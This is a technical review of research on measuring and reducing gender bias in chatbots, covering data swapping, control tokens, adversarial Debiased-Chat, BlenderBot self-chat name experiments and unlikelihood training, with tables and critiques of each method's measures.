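The "no gendered words" token cut the use of gendered words by roughly half or more, but it didn't make the use of masculine and feminine words more equal. In replies to ConvAI2, the two were almost equally common before, but feminine words were twice as common afterwards. In replies to Reddit, masculine words remained about three times as common as feminine ones.

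The token also nearly halved the share of flagged replies. Fewer gendered words can't be the whole explanation, because when Xu and colleagues blocked a list of gendered words during generation, the flagged share fell only from 10.0% to 9.4%. Reddit replies without gendered words probably differ in other ways, such as topic and tone, and the model may have learned these differences too.

Human judges preferred the original and steered models equally often as partners for a long conversation. Perplexity rose from 8.8 to 9.7, which means the model predicted human text less well.

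The hardest test used 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Judges accepted 55.0% of the original model's replies and 55.6% of the steered model's, a difference of one conversation. Xu and colleagues say this may be the wrong test for a method aimed at gender bias. They still recommend the method because it doesn't make the chatbot less engaging, but they call for better measures of its effect.

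The method sorts replies by whether they contain gendered words, so it can miss sexist ones. In one of their examples, the original BlenderBot was told that women belong in the home and answered, "They sure do." This reply endorses a sexist claim, but it fits the "no gendered words" bin because it contains none.

### Better ways to swap

Most later work on rebalanced data has tried to improve the swapping of gendered words. *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* (2020) describes swapping them in a dialogue message and its reply together, so that a question about a man doesn't receive an answer about a woman.

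Names cause similar mismatches, as when "Laura taught herself" becomes "Laura taught himself". An earlier method by Hall Maudslay and colleagues uses American records to pair women's and men's names that are about equally common and equally specific to one gender. It also replaces about half of the texts with swapped versions instead of adding copies, because duplicates might give the text unnatural statistics.

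Tokpo and Calders (2023) found in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* that this method still makes obvious mistakes. It changed an accountant's bachelor's and master's degrees to "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". It also wrote that a man taught "herself" programming, because "herself" wasn't on the list.

They trained a model to do the swapping instead. They needed pairs of original and swapped texts, which they made in four steps:

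1. A program swaps words and names from a list.
2. A language model finds words that look out of place, such as "Spinster", and blanks them out.
3. Another language model fills the gaps with words that fit the context.
4. A gender classifier removes any text whose gender hasn't changed.

The new model learned from these pairs, and training also penalized it whenever a second classifier labeled its output with the original gender. It corrected many of the old errors but introduced a few new ones, such as changing a nurse's bachelor's degree to a master's.

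Tokpo and Calders measured the effect on bias by training classifiers on the swapped texts. One task was to tell from a short biography whether someone worked in a male-dominated or female-dominated occupation. The gap between women and men in the rate of correct positive answers fell from 0.105 to 0.043 with the new method and to 0.045 with the list. On a second task, recognising toxic comments, the list did better, with a gap of 0.021 compared with 0.039 for the new method. Tokpo and Calders had deliberately made both datasets more unbalanced, so the improvements may be larger than ordinary data would give.

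People can write better examples for such a model to learn from. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) collected 98,000 human rewrites that change the demographic group of a person mentioned in a text and used them to train a rewriting model. FairBERTa, a language model trained from the start on text altered this way, scored better on fairness without doing worse on other tasks.

### Rewriting the swapped sentences

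Training on swapped text can make a model worse at language, because the swaps produce sentences that people rarely write. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rephrase each swapped sentence with more context. They then discarded the 30% of rephrased sentences for which the model being trained had the highest uncertainty.

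They measured uncertainty with semantic entropy. For each sentence, a language model writes several rephrasings, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. With n groups, the entropy is approximately:

−(1/n) × [ln p(meaning 1) + … + ln p(meaning n)]

If all the rephrasings share one meaning, its probability is 1 and the entropy is 0. If they are split equally among four meanings, each has a probability of 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39.

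The results for two older models show the added effect of the rewriting. The stereotype score is the percentage of test items on which a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score is the percentage of items on which it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

| Training | BERT, stereotype | BERT, language | GPT-2, stereotype | GPT-2, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
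| Original model | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.17 | 77.46 |
| Plain swapping | 58.55 | 68.41 | 57.34 | 69.61 |
| Swapping, rewriting and filtering | 57.75 | 78.67 | 56.13 | 75.25 |

Plain swapping lowered BERT's language score by more than eleven points and brought its stereotype score only 1.4 points closer to 50. Rewriting recovered most of the loss and reduced the stereotype score a little further, though both models were still biased toward stereotypes. On a second stereotype test, plain swapping brought GPT-2's score slightly closer to 50 than the new method did. Parihar and colleagues tested models with up to about one billion parameters and did not test any of them in conversation.

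In *RedditBias*, Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues (2021) tested whether such methods harm a chatbot's conversation, using DialoGPT, a conversational model trained on Reddit. They took stereotyped phrases from real comments, replaced the group in each phrase and checked whether the model assigned the stereotyped version a higher probability. After applying four methods of reducing bias, they also tested how well the model kept track of a user's requests and generated replies. Some methods removed bias without harming these abilities. However, DialoGPT had shown significant bias in only two of the five comparisons, both about religion, so the study offers little evidence on whether the methods reduce gender bias.

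### Preference pairs and swaps at the time of answering

Current assistants learn partly from pairs of better and worse answers, so developers can also rebalance those pairs. In *GenderAlign*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) first checked HH-RLHF, a widely used public set of such pairs. Of 3,154 preferred answers on gender bias, 293 were biased, so a model could learn bias from the data meant to remove it.

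They built a replacement with about 8,000 short dialogues. Its topics came from 3,217 biased sentences in CORGI-PM, 626 sexist remarks about work and 404 passages from books on gender. GPT-3.5 turned each topic into a question and an unbiased answer. A version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions but not on human preferences then answered the same question. In one dialogue, someone asks whether it isn't normal for women to cook at home, and the biased answer agrees that this is their traditional role.

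Human evaluators found that 99.7% of the preferred answers were free of gender bias, but only 50.4% of the rejected ones were biased. So in about half of the pairs, the preferred answer was better for other reasons. A model trained on these pairs may partly learn to write like GPT-3.5.

Models trained on GenderAlign with direct preference optimisation showed less bias in tests than models trained on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. Some of the evidence came from 836 held-out GenderAlign questions that closely resemble the training questions, and GPT-3.5, which had written the preferred answers, was also one of the judges. Further evidence came from human evaluators, two other language models and two existing benchmarks.

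Swapping can also happen after training. *DebiasRAG* (2026) keeps a collection of biased texts and retrieves those most similar to a user's question. A program swaps words in them according to a list, adapts the result to the question and gives it to the model as extra context. The method doesn't require retraining the model, but it starts from a fixed word list, as the 2019 swaps did.

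## Comparing replies to paired messages and training the difference away

Swapping "he" for "she" can be used to test a finished chatbot as well as to balance its training data. The tester sends two messages that differ only in their gendered words and compares the replies. Liu and colleagues did this on a large scale in 2019, and by the end of 2020 the same group had tried three training methods to remove the difference between the replies.

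### From paired messages to a test statistic

The researchers took Twitter messages that contained gendered words, such as "dad" or "mom", and made a copy of each with those words swapped. Their generative and retrieval models each answered 300,000 such pairs. An offence detector labelled each reply offensive or inoffensive, and the sentiment program VADER rated it from −1 to 1. Because short texts are hard to rate, the researchers counted only ratings above 0.8 as positive and below −0.8 as negative. They also counted career words such as "engineer" and family words such as "wedding" in the replies.

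They define bias as the average difference in score within the pairs:

B = average of [M(reply to male message) − M(reply to female message)]

M can be any score, such as 1 for an offensive reply and 0 for an inoffensive one. In the preprint, a model is fair if B is below a small threshold. The definition needs the absolute value of B. B is negative when replies about women are more offensive, so taken literally, the definition would count a model as fair however large that difference was.

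A difference could also arise by chance, so the later version of the paper adds a Z-statistic, which divides the difference by its expected random variation:

Z = (mean for men − mean for women) / √(variance for men / n + variance for women / n)

Here n is the number of pairs. For a yes-or-no score with rate p, the variance is p × (1 − p). The generative model gave offensive replies to 36.763% of the male messages and 40.098% of the female ones, so the variances are 0.2325 and 0.2402.

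Z = (0.36763 − 0.40098) / √(0.2325 / 300,000 + 0.2402 / 300,000) = −0.03335 / 0.001255 ≈ −26.6

By convention, a Z beyond ±1.96 is statistically significant, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. But with this many pairs, a gap of only a quarter of a percentage point would also be significant. The actual gap is about 10,000 extra offensive replies, or one for every 30 pairs.

| Measure | Generative, men | Generative, women | Retrieval, men | Retrieval, women |
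|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies (%) | 36.8 | 40.1 | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| Positive replies (%) | 2.62 | 2.53 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Negative replies (%) | 0.71 | 1.15 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 5.9 | 5.3 | 20.8 | 15.6 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 34.2 | 53.3 | 144.3 | 171.5 |

The preprint gives the retrieval model's offence rates as 0.2108% and 0.2376%. These are almost certainly proportions mislabelled as percentages, since the same model scored 12% to 16% in a parallel test on race. The table therefore shows these rates and the model's sentiment rates multiplied by 100.

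The generative model's largest relative gaps were in negative replies, which were 61% more common for women, and family words, which were 56% more common. The retrieval model had smaller gaps on both, but a larger gap in career words. People had written all of its replies, so its bias came from which reply it chose for each message.

### Who the test is about

Liu and colleagues conclude that dialogue systems are less friendly when talking to women than to men. But their test doesn't specify the user's gender. A user of any gender could write "she has a really cute laugh", and swapping "she" for "he" changes only the gender of the person discussed, which is the ABOUT dimension. A few pairs on the list, such as "sir" and "madam", can be forms of address, but the test doesn't separate them from the rest.

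To test how a chatbot treats women and men who use it, researchers have to vary the user's gender. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) did this with mirrored descriptions of conflicts in which the user had behaved aggressively. All ten models used more punitive and accusatory wording with men, and more empathetic and therapeutic wording with women. This is consistent with the 2019 result, because a model can treat women worse when they are the topic and better when they are the users.

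Recent models also respond differently depending on the gender of the person discussed. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), models rated the acceptability of torturing or abusing a man or a woman on a seven-point scale. Qwen3.6 always rated abuse 1 when the victim was a woman and 7 when the victim was a man. Mistral Small 4 tended to rate torture higher when the victim was a woman, so one model's results don't reliably predict another's.

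As with the LIGHT personas, no single text in the 2019 test reveals the bias. Someone who saw only an offensive reply from the generative model and guessed that it answered a female message would be right 52% of the time, compared with 62% for a negative reply.

### What else a swap can change

The list of word pairs matches "his" with "her" but leaves out "him", so "he says I should call him" becomes "she says I should call him", which seems to be about two people. The list also changes "manager" to "manageress", but only "manager" counts as a career word, so a reply that merely repeats the word adds to the career gap.

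Models can also react to changes in wording that have nothing to do with gender. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 answered 919 medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of its answers and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, which were statistically indistinguishable. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every swap with a harmless edit of similar length. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) used a simpler baseline, asking a model for feedback on 300 unchanged essays a second time to see how much the feedback varied without any edit.

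This criticism is less damaging to the 2019 study, which measured the direction of the differences as well as how often replies changed. Random reactions to wording go both ways and largely cancel out over 300,000 pairs. The effects of unusual words such as "manageress" might not cancel out, and the study had no baseline that would reveal them. Paired tests that include a baseline can still find real bias. Yang and colleagues, for example, detected a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from their biographies.

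### Two remedies and their side effects

Liu and colleagues included two remedies for the generative model in their study, published at the COLING conference in December 2020. One was counterfactual data augmentation, which enlarged the training set from about 2.6 million dialogues to 4.2 million.

The other was word-embedding regularisation. A word's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The method adds a penalty for the distance between the embeddings of paired words:

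new loss = original loss + k × sum of distances between paired embeddings

If each word were represented by two numbers, "he" might be (3, 1) and "she" (0, 5), a distance of 5 apart. The researchers set k to 0.5, so this pair would add 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to the loss. Training reduces this penalty by moving the two words closer together.

| Measure | Original, men | Original, women | Augmentation, men | Augmentation, women | Regularisation, both |
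|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies (%) | 36.8 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 37.3 | 23.0 |
| Positive replies (%) | 2.62 | 2.53 | 1.89 | 1.70 | 1.82 |
| Negative replies (%) | 0.71 | 1.15 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 34.2 | 53.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

Augmentation more than halved the gap in offensive replies, but it doubled the small gap in positive ones. The paper reports that the differences are no longer statistically significant, but its table gives p-values below 0.00001 for both gaps.

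The gap in family words closed because the model almost stopped using them. Their frequency fell by 92% in replies about men and by 95% in replies about women. This treats the two groups equally, but it would not suit someone who wants to talk about their parents.

Regularisation reduced every gap to zero at the precision reported. If "he" and "she" have the same embedding, the paired messages are identical inputs, so the model gives both the same reply and B is zero for any measure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to give similar replies for both genders, which may make its conversation less varied. In a later example from the group, a regularised model answered messages about a sick boy and a sick girl with the same sentence, "I don't think she is", twice over.

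### Acceptable and biased gender features

The group's third attempt, Debiased-Chat, was meant to avoid identical replies. *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning* warns that the older methods could produce sentences such as "he gave birth to a baby". The paper distinguishes acceptable gender features that a reply should keep, such as "actress" for a woman who acts, from biased ones it should lose, such as "jealous" in "I'm sure she's a little jealous". A model said this of a woman but predicted that a man in the same situation would be "a great guest".

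In the 2019 study by Dinan and colleagues, evaluators found the speaker's gender harder to guess after mitigation. Debiased-Chat, by contrast, is meant to keep the gender of the person discussed easy to recognise, but only from acceptable features.

The researchers built a corpus of supposedly unbiased utterances to show the system what acceptable features look like. They collected utterances containing masculine words or feminine words, but not both. Then they removed any that were offensive, strongly positive or strongly negative, or that contained a career or family word. This left 288,255 utterances from Twitter and 57,598 from a Reddit forum about films.

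The filter can remove harmless sentences and keep biased ones. It removes "she is a nurse" but can keep "she is a doctor", because "nurse" is on the career list and "doctor" isn't. "Mother", "father", "wife" and "husband" are listed as family words, so the corpus has no examples of these common gendered nouns. "Women belong in the kitchen" contains no listed career or family word and no strong sentiment, so it would count as unbiased unless the offence detector flagged it.

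### Separating the features

The researchers used this corpus to train an autoencoder, a model that learns to convert a text into numbers and reconstruct the text from them. This one divides the numbers into two groups, 200 for acceptable gender features and 800 for everything else. The larger group should hold the content of the utterance, along with any biased features when the system later processes a biased reply.

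Small classifiers called discriminators enforce the division. Two of them predict gender, one from the acceptable features and the other from the remaining features. Training rewards the autoencoder when the first discriminator succeeds and when the second fails. Training one model to make another fail in this way is called adversarial learning. Two more discriminators try to predict the utterance's ordinary words, which should be possible only from the remaining features.

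The printed formula for making the gender prediction fail seems to have the wrong sign. It is the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

−(p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p))

The paper says that minimising this value leads to an even split, but the value is highest at an even split, where it is 0.69, and falls to 0.33 when p is 90%. Minimising it would make the prediction more confident, so training needs to minimise the negative of this formula. The mistake may be in the paper but not in the code.

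After training, a classifier that used the acceptable features identified gender with 97% accuracy on Twitter and almost 100% on Reddit. With the remaining features, its accuracy was 68% on Twitter and 60% on Reddit. The researchers call this "just slightly higher than random guess", but 68% is well above 50%, so some information about gender had clearly stayed in features that should not have contained it.

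Later evidence also suggests that factual gender is hard to separate cleanly from stereotypes. In *GKnow* (2026), Veloso and Schütze looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 7B that connect "woman" with "she", which is factual, and "nurse" with "she", which is a stereotype. The parts overlapped heavily. When they switched off the neurons most involved in stereotypes, the models also became much worse at factual gender, yet their scores on some bias tests improved. Debiased-Chat changes a model through training instead, so it won't necessarily fail in the same way, but it also depends on distinguishing factual gender from stereotypes.

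### Training the dialogue model

The researchers first trained a dialogue model in the usual way and then repeated three steps:

1. They trained a discriminator to guess, from the remaining features of a reply, whether the message was about a man or a woman.
2. They trained the dialogue model to make that guess fail, while helping another discriminator guess correctly from the acceptable features.
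3. They trained the dialogue model on conversations without gendered words, to preserve its general ability.

In the second step, the dialogue model minimises a combined loss:

L = L(reply) + L(acceptable) + L(remaining)

L(reply) is the usual penalty for giving the human reply a low probability. L(acceptable) is the cross-entropy of the other discriminator's gender prediction. L(remaining) should be lowest when the discriminator from the first step gives each gender a probability of 50%. The three losses have equal weight.

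If the model uses "jealous" only in replies about women, the discriminator that receives the remaining features learns to predict "woman" from that word. The dialogue model can reduce its loss by using the word equally often for both genders, or by dropping it. Using "she" doesn't add to this part of the loss, provided the autoencoder has put it among the acceptable features.

A tiny change in the model's weights usually leaves the drawn word the same, so training has no signal for how to adjust them. To solve this, the researchers used the Gumbel-Softmax method, which replaces the drawn word with a weighted blend of possible words during training. The blend changes smoothly with the model's weights.

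Training stops when the model passes a fairness test on a separate set of paired messages. The test uses the 2019 measures, and the model passes on a measure if the p-value is at least 0.05.

### What Debiased-Chat changed

The group compared four models on 30,000 new message pairs from each dataset. Each cell in the Twitter results below shows the figure for men, then for women.

| Measure | Original | Augmentation | Regularisation | Debiased-Chat |
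|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive replies (%) | 17.5 / 22.3 | 30.8 / 32.1 | 24.1 / 24.1 | 12.8 / 13.3 |
| Positive replies (%) | 12.2 / 4.6 | 3.0 / 2.8 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 3.3 / 2.9 |
| Negative replies (%) | 0.4 / 1.9 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Career words per 1,000 replies | 13.6 / 1.9 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| Family words per 1,000 replies | 31.7 / 149.9 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 7.1 / 7.1 | 3.5 / 3.8 |

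Debiased-Chat greatly reduced the original gaps and was the only remedy that also made replies less offensive for both genders. On Reddit, its offence rates were 17.4% for men and 17.8% for women, compared with 21.3% and 27.3% originally. The regularised model eliminated the gap on Reddit, but its offence rate was 48.1% for both genders.

Replies about men and women again became more equal partly because they contained less of what was being measured. Positive replies became rarer for both genders, and most of those about men disappeared. Career and family words nearly disappeared too. The figures imply only about 18 career words in 30,000 replies about men and 12 in 30,000 about women, too few to show whether the model still associates careers with men.

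Debiased-Chat also failed one part of its own test, because the difference in positive replies on Twitter remained significant (p = 0.008). Stopping training when the model first passed may have contributed, since a model tested repeatedly can eventually pass by luck and then do worse on new messages.

Whether the gap passes the test also depends on the number of pairs. With 30,000 pairs, the remaining gap in offensive replies has a Z of −1.7, which passes. With the 300,000 pairs of the 2019 study, the same rates would give a Z of −5.5 and fail.

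The two papers describe similar original models trained on the same Twitter data, but the offence rate for men was 36.8% in one and 17.5% in the other. Different training settings or random variation may explain the gap. The significance tests account only for the choice of messages, so they don't measure how much the results would change if the model were trained again.

The quality of Debiased-Chat's replies held up well. Their single-word overlap with human replies rose from 7.40 to 7.65 on Twitter and from 11.92 to 12.79 on Reddit, though overlap in longer phrases fell slightly on Twitter. The share of distinct words rose on both datasets.

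These scores don't show whether a reply makes sense. When a message said that a "poor boy" was sick, the original model answered, "I'm sorry to hear that." Debiased-Chat answered, "He is a very handsome man." When the message was about a girl, Debiased-Chat said that it loved her and twice called her "a beautiful woman". The paper presents these replies as a success because it treats "handsome" and "beautiful" as acceptable gender features.

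### The same measures in three roles

The method uses the same four measures (offence, sentiment, career words and family words) to select utterances for the "unbiased" corpus, to determine when training stops and to score the finished model's bias. A good score therefore shows that the method can reduce the differences it was built to reduce. That is an achievement, since augmentation sometimes made them worse, but it is weak evidence for the claim that the model is free of gender bias.

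A model could pass all these tests and still describe women and men in stereotyped ways. In an example from *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), models continued the same text with different pronouns. The continuation for "he" was assertive and critical, while the one for "she" praised "her deep understanding" and thoughtful communication. Neither version is offensive, and counting career and family words would probably miss the difference.

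Paired messages also leave out much of how real conversations differ. In *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024), Chen, Ji and Evans built a simple classifier that inferred occupations from biographies while ignoring gendered words. Swapping those words did not change its predictions, so the paired gap was exactly zero. Its accuracy on the original biographies still differed between women and men in most occupations, because other words also correlated with gender.

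Chen and colleagues found much the same when they trained BERT on gender-swapped copies of biographies. The gap between paired biographies fell almost to zero, but the gap between real women's and men's biographies did not shrink significantly. Both gaps shrank when they combined swapping with rebalanced data. Debiased-Chat's fairness tests used only swapped messages, so they can't show whether it treats ordinary messages about women and men equally well.

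The Debiased-Chat paper argues that its framework is flexible enough to handle other definitions of bias, because a developer can filter a new corpus according to another definition and retrain the system. This is a reasonable plan for future work, but the existing results are not evidence about other kinds of bias.

It also requires a detector to recognise the new kind of bias in hundreds of thousands of utterances. Any biased utterance the detector misses enters the corpus as unbiased. The autoencoder might then treat the missed stereotype as an acceptable gender feature, and the combined loss would reward the chatbot for using it. The discriminators that keep ordinary words out of the acceptable features should limit this, but the replies about the sick children show that words for people's looks still got into them.

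## One classifier, several remedies: the self-chat experiments

A first name is often a chatbot's only clue to its user's gender. In 2021 Smith and Williams tested how BlenderBot's conversations change with the name a speaker gives. They used the three-way gender classifier to measure the difference and, in one of five remedies, to reduce it.

### Two copies of a chatbot and a first name

Smith and Williams had two copies of BlenderBot talk to each other, which is known as a self-chat. Each conversation lasted 12 turns, six per speaker. Speaker A always opened with "Hi! My name is [NAME]", using one of 383 names, and the model wrote everything after that. Both speakers had randomly chosen personas, which made the conversations less repetitive. The researchers generated about 920,000 conversations for each model they measured.

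In a self-chat, only Speaker B's lines are relevant to fairness to users, because they show how the chatbot treats someone with a given name. Speaker A's later lines show how the chatbot talks when it has that name itself.

Names don't have opposites the way "king" has "queen", so there is no reason to pair Danielle with Josh instead of James. The researchers therefore compared all the conversations that began with women's names with those that began with men's. They counted any measurable difference as bias, so a model that talked about sandwiches more often with women would count as biased. They acknowledge that some people might want a chatbot to respond to their identity, but chose as their starting point a chatbot that assumes nothing from a name.

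BlenderBot disproportionately used words such as "mom", "mall", "fashion" and "waitress" after women's names, and "finance", "poker", "salesman" and "unemployed" after men's. It mentioned electricians and plumbers more often after men's names, and receptionists and nutritionists more often after women's, much as in the American workforce. Most occupations came up more often after men's names.

Some effects of names have little to do with stereotypes. BlenderBot often answered "Hi! My name is Martha" with "WHY DID YOU SAY THAT NAME", probably because Reddit users quote that line from the film *Batman v Superman*. The paper also reports that BlenderBot often discussed whether Black speakers' names were "real". Of all the uses of "real name", 96% followed names associated with Black people, but the appendix shows that more than 90% followed a single name, Prince, which BlenderBot treated as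 the musician's.

### Classifier bias and token bias

To measure gender bias over whole conversations, Smith and Williams ran the 2020 classifier on every line after the introduction. It predicted the speaker's gender (AS) for Speaker A's lines and the listener's gender (TO) for Speaker B's. Both predictions are guesses about Speaker A. If the lines contained no trace of the name's gender, the classifier would be right half the time, so the measure is:

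classifier bias = average accuracy − 50%

For the largest BlenderBot, the classifier was right 51.40% of the time, which gives a classifier bias of 1.40 percentage points. The bias was only 0.15 points for names where less than 75% of bearers are of one gender, and 1.53 points for names where more than 99% are. This is good evidence that the measure responds to the gender of the name.

The second measure, token bias, doesn't involve the classifier. For each model, a program sorts all the tokens by how much more often they occur with women's names than with men's. It divides the sorted list into six bins, each of which covers about a sixth of all the text, and calculates how unevenly the two groups of conversations use each bin. The final score combines the six results:

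token bias = √(bin 1² + bin 2² + … + bin 6²)

The original model overused the most feminine bin by 5.90% and the most masculine by 7.61%. These two bins alone give a score of √(0.0590² + 0.0761²) = 0.096, and the other four raise it only to 0.098.

Token bias includes differences that hardly matter. The names Danielle, Sarah and Michelle were among the words most overused after women's names, so a chatbot's score rises when it repeats its user's name more often. Sorting the tokens by their imbalance before measuring it also lets random variation raise the score, so even a model that ignored names completely would score slightly above zero.

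### Larger models and earlier turns

| Model | Parameters | Classifier bias (points) | Match with real occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3B | 2.7 billion | 1.40 | 0.58 |
| BlenderBot 400M | 400 million | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| BlenderBot 90M | 90 million | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| DialoGPT | 345 million | 0.57 | 0.23 |

The last column gives the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and how often the occupation came up with women's names. It rises steadily with the size of the BlenderBot model, but classifier bias doesn't, because the 90M model has more of it than the 400M model. Random variation among the conversations is unlikely to explain that gap, since I roughly estimate that it would move each figure by no more than about 0.1 points. The gap may come from training, because Smith and Williams made the 400M model by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large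 one), while the 90M model was an earlier release. The claim that larger models are more biased therefore depends mainly on the 3B model.

Bias was strongest just after the introduction and declined as the conversation went on. The researchers suggest that an introduction creates an opportunity for gendered topics. The conversation also shifts away from the name and toward the personas' hobbies and jobs.

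Names still influence much newer models. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, collected 300,000 responses from six models that run on a user's own computer. Asked to fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names, the models more often chose names that were less stereotypically male. Gender had a larger effect than age, popularity or race, though the results depended heavily on the sentence. The task measures which name a model chooses, not how it would treat a user with that name. Some developers do test for such treatment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists a "First-Person Fairness Evaluation", a kind of test that OpenAI designed for chatbots that can see a user's name.

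### Name scrambling and two kinds of label

All five remedies involved fine-tuning the largest BlenderBot on its own self-chats. In the simplest, name scrambling, a program replaced Speaker A's name with another chosen at random from the list, so a conversation about shopping that began with Danielle might begin with Josh instead. After enough examples, the name no longer predicts the topic. The paper doesn't specify whether the program also changed later mentions of the name, and if it didn't, the model would have learned to call people by the wrong name.

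Two remedies used control tokens. In one, the gender classifier determined each line's token. If it gave the line a probability above 55% of being masculine or feminine, the token named the speaker and that gender. Otherwise, the token was "neutral". When the chatbot was in use, the token was always "neutral".

The other version used word frequencies. For each token, the researchers calculated how common it was in conversations with names of one gender, compared with all conversations. They averaged these ratios over each line and labelled the line "bias" if the average exceeded 1.008, or "no_bias" if it didn't. One word can be enough to cross the threshold. If a ten-token line after a woman's name has nine tokens with a ratio of 1.00 and "mall" with a ratio of 1.10, the average is 1.01 and the line is labelled "bias".

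The classifier labels a line by how masculine or feminine it sounds, regardless of the name. The word-frequency label depends on whether the line is typical of conversations with the name's gender, so the same remark about a mall can count as biased after the name Danielle and unbiased after Josh.

### Penalising overused words

The last two remedies used unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to stop models from repeating themselves. When one of their models always chose the most probable next token, 43% of the word sequences in its text were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct token. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of unwanted ones, by adding this penalty for each:

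−ln(1 − P(unwanted token))

The penalty is 0.69 when the model gives the unwanted token a probability of 50%, and 0.11 when the probability is 10%.

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to dialogue. Among other things, they penalised words that a chatbot used more often than people do, with larger penalties for greater overuse. This reduced the chatbot's use of common words by nine percentage points, to the human rate.

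Smith and Williams kept the weights but changed the comparison. They penalised tokens that were overused in conversations with one gender:

loss = −ln P(next token) − k × w × ln(1 − P(overused token))

Here w is the extent of the overuse, and k sets the overall strength of the penalty. In the token-level version, the penalty applied to overused tokens in the training conversations. If one of these conversations mentioned a mall after Danielle's introduction, the first part of the loss encouraged "mall" while the second discouraged it.

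The token-level version covers only contexts that occur in the training text, and a chatbot in use soon produces others. The sequence-level version therefore stopped each conversation at a random point, had the model write the rest of its text, and penalised the overused tokens in what it wrote. Welleck and colleagues had added a sequence-level version for the same reason.

### What happened to the two measures

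The original model generated replies using beam search, with a minimum length for each reply. The tuned models used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, and had almost no minimum length. Smith and Williams also tuned one model on unaltered self-chats and used greedy decoding for it, so that model is the fairest baseline for the remedies.

| Model | Classifier bias, Speaker A | Classifier bias, Speaker B | Classifier bias, average | Token bias |
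|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3B | 1.22 | 1.54 | 1.40 | 0.098 |
| Tuning on self-chats only | 0.89 | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.103 |
| Name scrambling | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.035 |
| Control by classifier labels | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.215 |
| Control by word frequencies | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.12 | 0.150 |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 0.95 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.108 |
| Unlikelihood, sequence-level | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.074 |

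Controlling the model with classifier labels lowered classifier bias from 1.40 to 0.89, but plain tuning had already lowered it to 1.10. The labels account for only the last 0.21 points, and none of that improvement is in Speaker A's lines. Token bias more than doubled, meaning that the model's vocabulary differed more between women's and men's names after this remedy than before it.

This comparison should have favoured the model trained with the classifier's labels, because the same classifier scored the results. That model still did worse than every other remedy except token-level unlikelihood, which was no better than plain tuning.

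Control by word frequencies has the lowest average classifier bias, but positive and negative readings partly cancel in that average. The reading of −0.20 means the classifier guessed the wrong gender slightly more often than the right one, which is still a difference between women's and men's names. Ignoring the signs, the average is about 0.34, the same as for sequence-level unlikelihood. This remedy also raised token bias, even though its labels came from the word frequencies that token bias measures.

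Name scrambling did best overall, cutting both measures by well over half compared with plain tuning. Token bias doesn't depend on the classifier, so the improvement can't be a quirk of the classifier alone.

Smith and Williams suggest that name scrambling and unlikelihood training directly weaken the link between names and words. Control tokens are less direct, because the model has to learn which features of a line go with which label. This fits the results for both kinds of control, but it can't be the whole explanation, since token-level unlikelihood is just as direct and didn't help here. It also explains better why control tokens might fail to help than why they would make the vocabulary more uneven. The paper doesn't break token bias down by word, so the increase could come from stereotyped topics or from something as harmless as repeating the user's name.

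None of the remedies clearly made the conversations less offensive. An offensiveness classifier flagged 0.23% of the original model's lines, compared with 0.18% after name scrambling and 0.35% after sequence-level unlikelihood training.

### From names to nouns and stereotyped sentences

A remedy that works on names might only have taught the model to ignore names. To check this, Smith and Williams changed the opening line to "Hi! I am a/an [ADJECTIVE] [NOUN]", with adjectives such as "elderly" and nouns such as "woman". They also measured how often each model gave the more stereotyped of two sentences a higher probability, using 497 pairs from the StereoSet test and 262 from the CrowS-Pairs test. All figures below are percentage points above 50%.

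| Model | Adjectives and nouns | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 3B | 2.92 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| Tuning on self-chats only | 2.47 | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Name scrambling | 2.32 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Control by classifier labels | 2.85 | 8.1 | 6.1 |
| Control by word frequencies | 1.75 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Unlikelihood, token-level | 1.99 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Unlikelihood, sequence-level | 1.26 | 9.8 | 8.4 |

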